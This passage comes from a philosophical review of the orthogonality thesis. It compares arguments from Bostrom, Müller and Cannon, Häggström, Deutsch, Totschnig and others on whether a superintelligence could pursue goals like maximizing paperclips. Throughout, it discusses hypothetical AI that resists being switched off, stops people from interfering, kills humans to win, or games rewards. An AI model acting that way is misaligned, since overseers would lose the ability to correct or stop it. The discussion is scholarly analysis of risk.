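| Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence", as Fletcher and Vu Khan describe it | No | No | Yes, serving people |

Writers still use Bostrom's 1997 list, sometimes with the wrong date. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) discuss Bostrom's 2014 book and say that he defines a superintelligence as an intellect far above humanity's in every domain that matters in practice. They give scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom as examples of these domains. This wording combines the 1997 list with a phrase about domains that resembles the book's. Their own definition of superintelligence, a few paragraphs later, omits the list.

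El Louadi and Ben Romdhane also change Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine by requiring that it be able to improve its own architecture. Good had inferred this ability from his definition, arguing that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would be able to design better machines.

A critic who says that a truly wise machine would never devote itself to paperclips is responding to the word "wisdom" in Bostrom's wording from 1997 and 2003. The objection applies to the paper that introduced the paperclip maximizer, because Bostrom used that wording there. But the two definitions in his 2014 book don't contain the word, so the critic would first have to show that wisdom about goals is one of the "domains of interest" and that it is a kind of cognitive performance.

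## Whether including wisdom concedes anything to critics of orthogonality

If a superintelligence has more general wisdom than any human, as Bostrom's 1997 definition requires, it may seem too wise to devote itself to paperclips. A critic of the orthogonality thesis can set out the argument in four steps:

1. A superintelligence far surpasses the best humans in practically every field, including wisdom and ethics.
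2. Wisdom includes knowing which ends are worth pursuing.
3. Anyone who knows which ends are worth pursuing pursues them.
4. So a superintelligence pursues worthwhile ends and can't have just any final goal.

Defenders of the thesis can accept the first step even for Bostrom's later definitions, which omit the word "wisdom". The mathematician Olle Häggström, who defends the argument for existential risk in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, thinks ethical reasoning is clearly one of the "domains of interest" in Bostrom's 2014 definition. A machine wouldn't need perfect wisdom to see that the Earth is worth more than a great many paperclips, since most people can already see it. The dispute is about what wisdom consists of and whether having it changes what an agent wants.

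### Three kinds of wisdom

Suppose a doctor knows that seeing her children grow up matters more than another promotion, and is very good at persuading overworked patients to go home earlier, but still works every evening and weekend herself. People might call her wise because she knows what matters, or because she gives good advice. Others might say she isn't wise, because she doesn't live by good ends.

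The paperclip maximizer could give excellent advice. It could tell a couple whether they would regret marrying, and would do so whenever this helped it get more wire for paperclips. A system could even give good advice without having an opinion about what matters. For example, an engineer could connect the aimless predictor to a program that gives clients the advice they are most likely to be grateful for in ten years.

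If wisdom means living by good ends, including it in the definition of superintelligence directly contradicts the orthogonality thesis, because an agent that is wise in this sense can't have paperclips as its only final goal. But a critic who insists on this meaning changes little more than the terminology. A paperclip maximizer would no longer count as a superintelligence, but it would be just as good at science, planning and persuasion, and people would have the same reasons to fear it.

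Behaving well is also different from having good ends. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three ways intelligence might lead a machine to treat people well: it might find this useful, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or value human welfare for its own sake. They judge each either insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately arrange it. For example, a paperclip maximizer that depends on people for wire has a reason to be kind to them only until it can make its own.

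Knowing what matters is the hardest case. The maximizer might know that a planet is worth more than any number of paperclips and still not care, and then its knowledge wouldn't limit its goals. To rule this out, the critic needs the third step of the argument, which connects knowledge with motivation.

Social skill raises the same problem, because a fraudster can understand people as well as a nurse does and still not care about them. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* defends the orthogonality thesis, and its definition of a superhuman AI includes the ability to motivate employees better than anyone else. If motivating people takes only knowing what to say, the critic has to show that understanding people's feelings makes an agent care about them. Torturers are a reason to doubt that it does, since they understand pain well enough to cause it.

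### Whether moral knowledge motivates

Motivational internalism, as *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines it, is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be wrong necessarily has at least a minimal motivation not to do it. Externalists deny that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily connected. They think a shopper who knows that stealing is wrong must also want to do what is right to be motivated not to steal.

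Externalism doesn't imply that machines will behave badly. *Meta-ethics and AI* points out that an externalist can still believe an AI could commit itself to acting on its moral judgements. The motivation would have to come from something other than those judgements, such as a desire to do right that the AI's designers gave it.

Internalism is also weaker than the third step of the critic's argument, because the motivation that comes with a moral judgement may be too slight to change what an agent does. A maximizer with a slight wish to spare a village might still flood it if the dam would power enough factories. Some internalists hold an even weaker view, on which a moral judgement motivates people only if they are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational. A paperclip maximizer might not meet either condition.

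The critic also has to assume that there are objective moral truths, a view called moral realism, and that a superintelligence could discover them. These assumptions are respectable. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, while 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% towards externalism. If realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower.

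Dung assumes for the sake of argument that internalism is true in its strong form, and argues that it still doesn't make a superintelligence safe. The usual objection to internalism is that amoralists seem possible. An amoralist might write excellent papers on ethics and advise other people well without feeling any motivation to do what is right. Internalists usually accept that such people could exist, but say that they don't sincerely judge anything to be right or wrong and that they use the word "ought" without fully meaning it.

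A machine could therefore say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. According to strong internalism, it wouldn't have made a genuine moral judgement, a result Dung calls "not comforting". Similarly, a chess club could declare that anyone who cheats isn't really playing chess, but this wouldn't stop the cheating.

Dung's reply works against internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A critic could make the stronger claim that no mind could come to understand ethics so well without starting to care, but this requires evidence about how minds develop. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's 2020 suggestion that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, among other evidence. If he is right, removing a machine's moral responsiveness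 might also make it worse at solving problems.

Dung answers that Railton's argument concerns moral abilities rather than final goals. This answer is good if being responsive to suffering means noticing it and predicting its effects, but weaker if it also means caring about it. Even then, as Dung says, the connection between intelligence and morality would make a moral superintelligence likely rather than certain, so Bostrom's thesis could still be literally true.

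In a summary of the paper, Dung also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and other intellectuals supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This is some evidence that intelligence and good values go together in people, but those scientists also had human instincts and upbringings, which a machine might lack.

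The dispute is much older than AI. As Müller and Cannon summarize it, Kant held that greater rationality or intelligence brings both better moral insight and more motivation to act on it, while Hume denied this. To apply Kant's view to machines, a critic of orthogonality has to assume that skill at prediction and planning comes with the kind of reason Kant had in mind, but a machine might have that skill without that kind of reason.

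Bostrom says that his thesis can draw support from Hume's theory of motivation but doesn't presuppose it. He suggests, among other possibilities, that even if Hume's theory is false, an agent might be extremely intelligent and never acquire the beliefs that would motivate it to be good. This fits badly with a definition on which a superintelligence surpasses people in general wisdom, if wisdom includes knowing what matters, because such a machine couldn't be ignorant of moral facts that ordinary people know.

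Including wisdom in the definition of superintelligence concedes a little to critics of orthogonality, because the thesis's defenders can no longer explain a superintelligence's bad goals by its ignorance of ethics. But Bostrom can still say that a desire for paperclips might override whatever motivation the machine's moral knowledge gives it.

### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon don't rely on the word "wisdom", but they also think that an intelligence broad enough to threaten humanity would be able to question its goals. They reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk as follows:

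1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They call the first premise the singularity claim. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them:

| Meaning of "intelligence" | AI would be out of control | Any intelligence can go with any goals |
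|---|---|---|
| General | True | Doubtful |
| Instrumental | Doubtful | True |

An argument that changes the meaning of a word in this way is invalid. For example, banks lend money and willows grow on banks, but it doesn't follow that willows grow on things that lend money. Müller and Cannon add that treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence doesn't help, because the orthogonality thesis would then be true only of that part, while the singularity claim requires the whole.

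The argument becomes valid if "intelligence" means the same in both premises, but Müller and Cannon argue that one premise is then false. If it means general intelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds ours should be able to reflect on its goals, revise them and act on the new ones, as people sometimes do. Müller and Cannon take humans as evidence against four replies a defender might give: that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, that they can but wouldn't, that they would never revise them, and that they would revise them but not act on the result.

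If "intelligence" instead means instrumental intelligence in both premises, Müller and Cannon grant that a machine could be superintelligent, since the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero already are within their own domains. But those programs aren't dangerous, because they deal only with the board. A program that seized power stations to improve its chess would have to change its "frame", meaning what it treats as relevant to the problem. People do this easily. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win.

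Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem of how to fight and stay alive stays roughly the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose one battle in order to win the war. They argue that only an intelligence like the general's could threaten humanity, and ask why a machine that can rethink its problem so broadly would not also question its own goals.

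The comparison helps them less than it seems to. The general gives up a battle because she still wants to win the war, so she changes an instrumental goal and keeps her final one. The paperclip maximizer does the same when it closes one factory to open a better one. To resemble the reviser, the general would have to ask whether the war was worth winning. Müller and Cannon have shown that a dangerous machine must be able to change its frame, but not that this ability would lead it to ask whether its final goal is worth pursuing.

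### Thoughts a Go machine could have

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a hugely improved version of AlphaGo and a list of 14 thoughts. They say that the argument for existential risk requires four of these to be accessible to the machine:

- It could win by bribing its opponent, so it will rob a bank.
- It can't win if someone turns it off.
- It has a better chance of achieving its goals the more it dominates the world.
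- It should kill all humans, because that would improve its chances of winning.

The same argument supposedly makes the other ten inaccessible:

- It is more honourable to win by superior play than by bribery.
- The machine is responsible for its actions.
- World domination might cause suffering and violate people's rights.
- Other things being equal, killing all humans has negative utility, it is better to keep a promise than to break it, and the machine should avoid stabbing its opponent because this hurts her.
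- Some things are more important than winning at Go, and some goals are better than others.
- Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, and maximal overall utility is better than minimal.

Müller and Cannon think the line between the two lists is arbitrary. Häggström replies that "accessible" is ambiguous. A thought is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. Since people can consider all 14 thoughts, a superintelligence can too. But greater intelligence can make a false thought less accessible in the strong sense. For example, an intelligent machine would consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese and reject it.

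This shows that the second list doesn't require a gap in the machine's understanding. A machine that cared only about Go could accept some of the second list. It would know that stabbing hurts and that taking over the world would make people suffer. It might also prefer consistent goals, since other agents can exploit inconsistent ones. But it would have no reason to avoid stabbing its opponent when stabbing helped it win. The line depends on what affects the machine's chances of winning, so it isn't arbitrary.

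Häggström's explanation of why the machine would reject the moral thoughts is less convincing. He says that to a machine that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means winning fewer games. Killing everyone would then have zero utility if it made no difference to the number of wins. But Müller and Cannon meant something else, and a superintelligence would know that. Häggström recognizes this objection and considers meanings that don't depend on the machine's goal. The machine could agree, for instance, that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or leave the world with less pleasure relative to suffering. He thinks it would probably respond, "Yes, but so what".

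### Two ways to repair the argument

Müller and Cannon consider two assumptions that might rescue the argument for existential risk. One is relativism, on which any goal is as good as any other. Reflecting on goals would then be impossible, and the orthogonality thesis would be true even of general intelligence. But according to Müller and Cannon, someone who warned of human extinction could then say only that it was bad by their own ethics, and couldn't discuss the matter with anyone who disagreed.

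Häggström calls this a straw man. He is very sceptical of moral realism but discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost every day. He also mentions the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who isn't a realist of the usual kind but is as certain as realists that stamping on babies is wrong.

The other assumption is that a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation. Müller and Cannon ask whether this is possible, whether a superintelligence could lack motivation altogether, and whether one without motivation would be dangerous. They conclude that anyone who makes this assumption no longer needs the orthogonality thesis.

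This is the weakest part of Müller and Cannon's case. An agent can lack moral motivation and still have other motivations, as the paperclip maximizer does. The orthogonality thesis also allows a machine to know its goal is wrong and pursue it anyway, so this assumption supports the thesis instead of replacing it. Müller and Cannon take the thesis to deny any relation between intelligence and the *ability* to reflect on goals, but Dung objects that it requires only that a superintelligence might not *want* to change them.

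### The charge that Bostrom uses three conceptions of intelligence

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar charge against Bostrom's 2014 book. It claims that he switches between three conceptions of intelligence: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do, a single quantity rather like IQ, and skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The post rates how likely four developments would be under each:

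| Development | Human range of abilities | Single quantity | Prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself very quickly | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| AI acquires all the "superpowers" | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| AI has absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| AI never changes its goals | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column makes all four developments likely. For example, social manipulation seems to require the full range of human abilities, which also includes pondering moral dilemmas, interpreting poetry and questioning one's own desires. According to the post, it is "extraordinarily unlikely" that an agent could do all this very well and still be convinced that it had no reason to do anything except make paperclips.

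The post is right that these conceptions differ and that Bostrom needs to show how they are connected. Whether his argument fails depends on how much a machine can achieve through skill at prediction and planning. A machine good enough at both could presumably learn which messages change people's minds, so social manipulation may not need a separate kind of ability. The post itself calls its ratings vague and subjective.

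It also treats the ability to question one's desires as a reason to expect an agent to give up an absurd one. A commenter replies that people can understand literature deeply, reason well about ethics and get on easily with others, and still want terrible things, and that there are too many historical examples to count. Such people are good evidence against the claim that these abilities guarantee good values. But they usually want other things as well, so they don't show that someone with these abilities could care only about something like paperclips.

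### Häggström's reply

Häggström thinks the argument for existential risk needs only instrumental intelligence because, in his view, even an agent's reflection on its own goals serves some goal.

Häggström goes through the four suggestions that Müller and Cannon reject. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since otherwise it wouldn't surpass people in every domain. He also agrees that it would act on any new goal it adopted, because he defines a machine's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. He isn't sure how often it would reflect on its final goals, but he thinks it would rarely or never revise them, except in special situations.

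Like Bostrom, he thinks an agent judges a change of goal by the goal it already has. If something prompts the maximizer to consider preserving ecosystems instead, it picks whichever choice would lead to more paperclips, which is nearly always keeping its present goal.

An exception would be a threat from a more powerful machine. In Häggström's example, the more powerful machine promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip in reach if it refuses. The maximizer agrees because this leads to more paperclips.

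The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips by some more fundamental standard. Häggström replied that a machine that changed its goal for that reason would never have been a true paperclip maximizer. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. One could likewise say that anyone who leaves a religion never truly believed in it. Häggström later admitted that his answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is defending.

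This circularity is the weakest point in his reply. An agent that judges every change by its present goal will usually keep that goal, but Müller and Cannon dispute that a general intelligence must judge changes this way. Their own argument also has a gap, since humans can revise their goals, but this doesn't show that every mind with our abilities would.

Defenders of the thesis therefore need to explain why humans differ from the maximizer. Bostrom suggests that people often let their goals drift because they don't know exactly what their goals are. Häggström similarly regards human flexibility as a possible sign of confusion rather than intelligence. He compares the maximizer's dedication to that of a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. But the comparison may help the critic, because most people would see the addict's single-mindedness as a failure of self-control,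 not as unusual clarity about what he wants.

Dung offers two other explanations. One is that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise either. This leaves out much of what people care about for its own sake, such as friendship or religion. The other is that training may fix a machine's goals independently of its reasoning. Engineers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to pursue almost any reward, and some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earned points.

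Those systems show that training can make a system very skilled at earning a pointless reward. They are weaker evidence about final goals, because a system may learn a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. Dung also leaves open whether engineers could use such varied rewards to train a system that handles complex tasks across the real world.

### What moral realism would change

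Häggström accepts that his reply would mostly fail if there were an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and discovering it would compel the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it were true, the maximizer would give up paperclips, unless the true morality happened to favour them. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) likewise concludes that only the strongest forms of moral realism would contradict the orthogonality thesis.

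*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But the maximizer might not be a genuine moral agent, so a critic of orthogonality would have to show that great intelligence is enough to make it one. *Against Coercion* claims only "a decent chance" that people and machines would agree on moral values, because it is unclear what the objective values are or how anyone would discover them.

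A machine that acted on the true morality might not be safe for people either. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it. Häggström cites an example from Bostrom's 2014 book. If the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence that followed it might turn all available matter into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains would be an inefficient use of that matter. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the superintelligence uses nearly all the other galaxies to produce pleasure.

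Häggström doubts the Tall Order but gives it some probability. He concludes that it lowers the risk from AI without removing it, and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years at about 10%.

Drawing on comments from Stuart Armstrong, Häggström also describes a possibility between Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. A machine that kept revising its goals might eventually settle on one. Under the orthogonality thesis, it could settle on almost any goal, and under the Tall Order on only one. In the intermediate case, it could settle on any of a moderate number of goals, some much better for people than others. Designers would then have less freedom than Bostrom's thesis implies, and would need to find a starting goal that the machine would eventually revise into a good one.

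## Creativity and personhood in conceptions of general intelligence

Müller and Cannon's evidence comes from humans, so it doesn't settle whether all minds with our abilities could revise their goals. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, tries to explain why they could. He thinks people invent new goals the same way they invent new scientific theories, so a machine that could do one could also do the other.

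### Deutsch on explanations and people

Deutsch's essay *Creative Blocks* (abridged version, Oxford Martin School, 2012) treats the ability to create new explanations as what defines a general intelligence. A long record of falling apples might be enough to predict that the next apple will fall, but explaining why it falls took the idea of curved space-time, which isn't in the record. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch holds that people create such ideas by guessing and then criticizing their guesses.

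In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch 2019), he argues that even imitation takes this ability. An early human who watched someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and put dry kindling in it had to guess what the person was trying to achieve. Bayesian reasoning, which adjusts the probability of each guess as evidence comes in, can choose between existing guesses but can't produce a new one. (AIXI avoids this problem only by starting with every computable hypothesis, which no real machine could do.)

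Deutsch has no doubt that a machine could be creative in this sense. He says the laws of physics imply that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory could simulate any physical object, including a brain. He calls anything that can create explanations a person, whether it consists of neurons or software. This differs from legal personhood, which companies have partly for administrative convenience, as Chesterman (2026) explains in *From Slaves to Synths*. Deutsch holds that an artificial person has moral rights, that taking away the computer it runs on could be murder, and that building in constraints on its thinking would be slavery.

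Deutsch writes that since Alan Turing designed a chess program in 1948, programmers have improved such programs by focusing them ever more narrowly on moves likely to lead to a fixed goal. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also refuse to play, choose the most interesting move over the winning one, or invent a new game. *Knowledge Creation and Its Risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks, includes his claim that AI, considered as a computer program, is the opposite of AGI. The imagined chess program would therefore have no general intelligence, and the aimless predictor would have some only if its forecasts came from explanations it had created.

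### From questioning a goal to improving it

Deutsch's case against the paperclip scenario runs roughly as follows:

1. A general intelligence can solve problems that nobody foresaw.
2. Nobody can say in advance which ideas those problems will require.
3. So a general intelligence must be able to consider any idea.
4. Goals are ideas too, so it must be able to question and replace any of its goals.
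5. It will therefore keep improving its goals, and won't devote itself to paperclips forever.

In a podcast hosted by Joseph Walker, *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch gives nuclear power as an example of an idea that nobody could have foreseen. In 1900, nobody would have said that people in 2000 could produce plenty of electricity from the uranium atom. A machine from 1900 that couldn't think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power.

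The example is a good reason not to restrict what a machine can think about, but not a reason to let it change its final goal, since a machine whose only goal was to produce electricity would also have had reason to study uranium. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the other guest, pressed Deutsch on this gap. Deutsch replied that a creative system always has conflicting goals, such as whether to pursue steam, solar or electrochemical power, and that it must be able to change the values it uses to choose between them. But steam and solar power are means of producing electricity, so a machine could choose between them by working out which would produce more, without changing its final goal.

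If a general intelligence can question any goal, the argument depends mostly on the claim that it will go on to improve its goals. For example, a lighthouse keeper might learn that every ship now navigates by satellite. If he lights the lamp to prevent wrecks, he has a reason to stop. But if he cares about the lamp for its own sake, he can question whether it's worth lighting, listen to everyone who thinks it isn't, and still light it, because nothing he has learned conflicts with his goal.

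In science, observation can show that a guess is wrong, as when a planet isn't where a theory predicted. Criticism can similarly show that some goals are impossible, conflict with each other or depend on false beliefs. The maximizer's goal needn't have any of these faults. To call it a mistake, Deutsch has to assume that some goals are better than others, whatever anyone wants. He does write that our conception of "good" needs continual improvement. But even if he is right, the maximizer might understand that another goal was better and not care, so he also has to assume that moral knowledge motivates whoever has it.

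Deutsch's examples suggest that a creative mind could have a single obsession. He lists "mentally warped" AGIs among the weapons that enemies of civilization might use, and says that setting out to create an AGI that couldn't help playing chess would be as immoral as raising a child who couldn't choose his own path in life. He reassures readers that such a mind would be bad at dealing with the unexpected, because the more narrowly someone channels a person's creativity, the worse that person becomes at overcoming unforeseen difficulties.

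Deutsch's evidence comes from prehistory. Early humans were creative enough to learn language and copy complicated skills, yet for hundreds of thousands of years they invented almost nothing. He thinks their societies used reward and punishment so effectively that people became unable even to want anything new.

This explanation is speculative. Even if it is correct, those societies suppressed new tools as well as new aims, whereas a paperclip maximizer would use any tool that made more paperclips. Some people also do very creative work while pursuing a narrow aim. A mathematician may spend ten years on one theorem and invent a new branch of the subject along the way. She presumably wants other things too, so the comparison is imperfect, but her case makes it plausible that creativity can serve a fixed goal.

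In a LessWrong discussion of *Creative blocks*, a reader replied that creativity must be some form of search. Deutsch agrees in the broadest sense, but says the search has no predetermined objective. That may be true of someone following their curiosity, but a chemist looking for a cure for malaria knows the objective from the start and may still need an idea nobody has had before.

Deutsch also accepts that a person can be creative and cruel. He expects some AGIs to be criminals, and writes that an exceptionally creative person who turns to evil can do enormous harm. He doesn't think this problem is unique to AGIs, because computers can speed up human thinking too. His solution is to raise AGIs as members of an open society with full human rights. In the dialogue, he estimates that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society, and says the most plausible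 route to an AGI disaster is a revolt by enslaved AGIs.

So Deutsch relies on upbringing and fair treatment, as well as intelligence, to produce good goals. That may be sensible, but children start with human instincts, and nobody knows whether the same upbringing would work on a mind without them.

### Totschnig's argument that goals depend on understanding

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2020) gives a different reason to expect an intelligent machine's goals to change. He argues that a general AI could have autonomy in Kant's sense, the capacity to "give oneself the law", which includes deciding what to aim for.

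Totschnig disputes Bostrom's argument that a rational agent will refuse to change its final goal, which Totschnig calls the finality argument. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, says some people draw the practical conclusion that anyone who wants a friendly AI must work out how to express friendliness as a utility function.

The finality argument assumes that an agent's goals are separate from its beliefs about the world. Totschnig objects that an agent's beliefs affect how it interprets its goal. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Steve Petersen, a superintelligence that wants to maximize paperclips has to decide whether a piece of bent wire is still a paperclip when there is no paper left and nobody to clip it. If it decides that the wire isn't a paperclip, it won't turn the whole universe into bent wire.

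Petersen suggests that programmers might avoid the problem by specifying an exact alloy, size and shape. Totschnig thinks even this could fail, because technical terms depend on scientific theories. Scientists define the metre by how far light travels in a vacuum in a certain time, so a new theory of light could change what a specification in metres means. A chemist today wouldn't know how to follow instructions to collect phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

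An AI might reinterpret its goal, which is a strong objection to controlling it by wording the goal carefully. But this doesn't show that the AI would judge whether the goal was worth having. A maximizer might decide that real paperclips need paper and users, then cover the Earth in offices and force billions of people to clip paper all day, without considering whether paperclips matter.

Totschnig also argues that an agent's beliefs affect whether it considers its goal valid. He reasons that a general AI would understand that a goal has force only because it serves some higher value or principle, so it would adopt only goals that its own values supported. Totschnig calls this argument "incontrovertible", but it fits instrumental goals much better than final ones. The lighthouse keeper can justify lighting the lamp because it prevents wrecks, and preventing wrecks because it saves lives.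 Unless such justifications go on forever, they end in something the agent values without any higher value to support it, and Bostrom's thesis allows an AI's final value to be paperclips.

Totschnig could reply that values have to come from somewhere, which limits what they can be. He considers four possible sources: the objective world, reason, an agent's evolution and its own will. He expects a general AI to change its original goal whichever source is correct. This is plausible if values come from the world or from reason, provided the AI cares about finding them. It is less plausible if they come from the agent's evolution or will, because a machine that had developed by making paperclips, and willed nothing else, could find reasons in both to continue.

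In his conclusion, the good news is that we needn't fear a paperclip AI, and the bad news is that we can't expect a superhuman AI to stay under our control. The good news goes further than his earlier claim that a general AI "may very well" modify its final goal, which leaves open that it may not. Even if it does, the new goal could be as bad as making paperclips if nobody can predict it.

Totschnig accuses his opponents of picturing future AI as a version of today's machines, which blindly carry out their tasks. The Ethics Blog (2022) suggests that he makes the opposite mistake of projecting human self-images onto AI. Both criticisms have some merit, because people are the only general intelligences anyone has been able to study at length.

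Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, draw on a philosophical tradition in which ethics is an internal constraint on autonomy, so a machine that set its own agenda without regard to ethics wouldn't be truly autonomous. By this standard, the paperclip maximizer lacks autonomy, though it could still turn the Earth into factories, because that requires only the ability to act without human direction.

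### Goertzel on the minds people might actually build

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel focuses more on which goals real systems are likely to have than on what general intelligence must include. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), he reviews Bostrom's 2014 book and objects to the words "in principle" in the orthogonality thesis. In principle, he writes, the laws of thermodynamics allow your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao, but nobody spends much time worrying about this.

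Goertzel also doubts that intelligence comes in well-defined levels. Some kinds of intelligence may suit some kinds of goals, and others may be very bad at working out how to achieve them. That is probably true, but an agent can have a goal it is bad at achieving, just as a tone-deaf person can want more than anything to be a great singer.

His point about how AGIs will come to exist is more persuasive. People will build particular systems, teach them and interact with them, and the systems will change themselves from that starting point. Because people won't pick minds at random from all the possible ones, the huge number of possible minds that don't care about people tells us little about the minds we will get.

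Goertzel also argues that keeping a fixed goal could be a disadvantage. Suppose two AIs compete by designing successors. One can design any successor it can think of, while the other will only design successors that share its goal. The first has more designs to choose from, so it is more likely to produce the winner. This is a good reason to doubt that a maximizer would survive among equally powerful rivals. But the AI that produces the most powerful successors wins, however little it has thought about what is worth doing, so an AI that revises its goals has no obvious advantage either.

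Unlike Deutsch, Goertzel doesn't expect goals to improve reliably. He thinks an AGI that starts with human-friendly goals and can modify itself freely will probably end up with different ones, and he partly agrees that these will have little in common with human values. He mainly disagrees with Bostrom about whether humans would probably die out as a result. He prefers to think of minds as open-ended, developing systems rather than reward-maximizers, and says the dangers look smaller that way.

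### Common sense, bodies and wills

Other critics think researchers have separated intelligence from too much of what makes it work in people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that human intelligence depends on emotions, bodies, culture and common sense. She sees nothing in psychology or neuroscience to suggest that pure rationality could exist apart from the things that shape our goals.

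Mitchell's objection works well against some stories about disastrous AI. Suppose a hospital asks a machine to empty the waiting room, and the machine locks the front door. If it thought the hospital wanted this, it lacks common sense and would probably fail at many other tasks, including taking over the world. But the machine might know exactly what the hospital meant and lock the door anyway, because it cared only about an empty room. Common sense wouldn't prevent that, and the maximizer is like this second machine. Mitchell's evidence is about people, and it would rule out the maximizer only if it applied to every possible kind of mind.

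*Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (Omeonga wa Kayembe, 2025) makes a related distinction between problem-solving and "problem-seeking", the process by which people identify needs and set goals. Omeonga wa Kayembe argues that problem-seeking depends on the body and emotions, as when hunger makes finding food a problem, and that human intelligence combines problem-seeking with problem-solving. She offers this as a criticism of the orthogonality thesis. But she also says that current AI solves problems but doesn't set goals as people do, which makes it easier to see how a machine could combine great skill with a goal set from outside. Her data, from 157 YouTube videos about AI, concern public attitudes and can't settle whether her criticism is right.

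Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith deny that machines could have minds. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that human intelligence depends on a complex system that nobody can model mathematically in a way that would run on a computer. They also argue that a machine could not have a will, so they think fears of a machine that wants to harm us are misplaced. Deutsch's argument from physics implies, contrary to their view, that a machine mind is possible in principle, but it doesn't show that anyone will manage to write the program.

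If Landgrebe and Smith are right about the will, neither the maximizer nor the reviser could really want anything, but that wouldn't make machines safe. A chess program has no will in the ordinary sense, yet it reliably finds moves that beat its opponents. A program that found ways to get more wire just as reliably, including ways to stop people interfering, would be dangerous whether or not it wanted the wire.

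### Pinker's criticism without a thick conception

Pinker finds the paperclip scenario "preposterous", but he doesn't think general intelligence includes the ability to judge goals. In the dialogue with Deutsch, he says that a system's goals are independent of its intelligence, an idea he traces to Hume. When Deutsch predicts a slave revolt, Pinker asks why a powerful computer would care whether it was a slave. He thinks people could ask it to find a new melody or cure, and it wouldn't want to get up and walk around unless someone had programmed that desire into it. Deutsch answers that such a system wouldn't be general, and that "if we want it to be creative, then it can't be obedient".

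Pinker instead bases his doubts about the danger on what AI can do and how engineers work. He regards intelligence as a set of mechanisms suited to particular problems, and sees little point in trying to get one system to do everything. He also thinks an AI couldn't quickly learn everything it needed, because knowledge comes from experiments such as clinical trials, which take time however fast the computer is. He considers safety part of good design, just as the engineers who make a bicycle tyre hold air also make sure it doesn't burst.

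A critic can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis and still reject the argument for existential risk. The thesis partly helps Pinker's case, because it implies that an intelligent machine needn't share the human desire for freedom or power. But if intelligence doesn't supply good goals, he has to rely heavily on engineers to do so, because a machine won't correct their mistakes just by becoming more intelligent. His question about slavery also leaves out instrumental goals, such as staying switched on to finish a job.

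### What evidence would count

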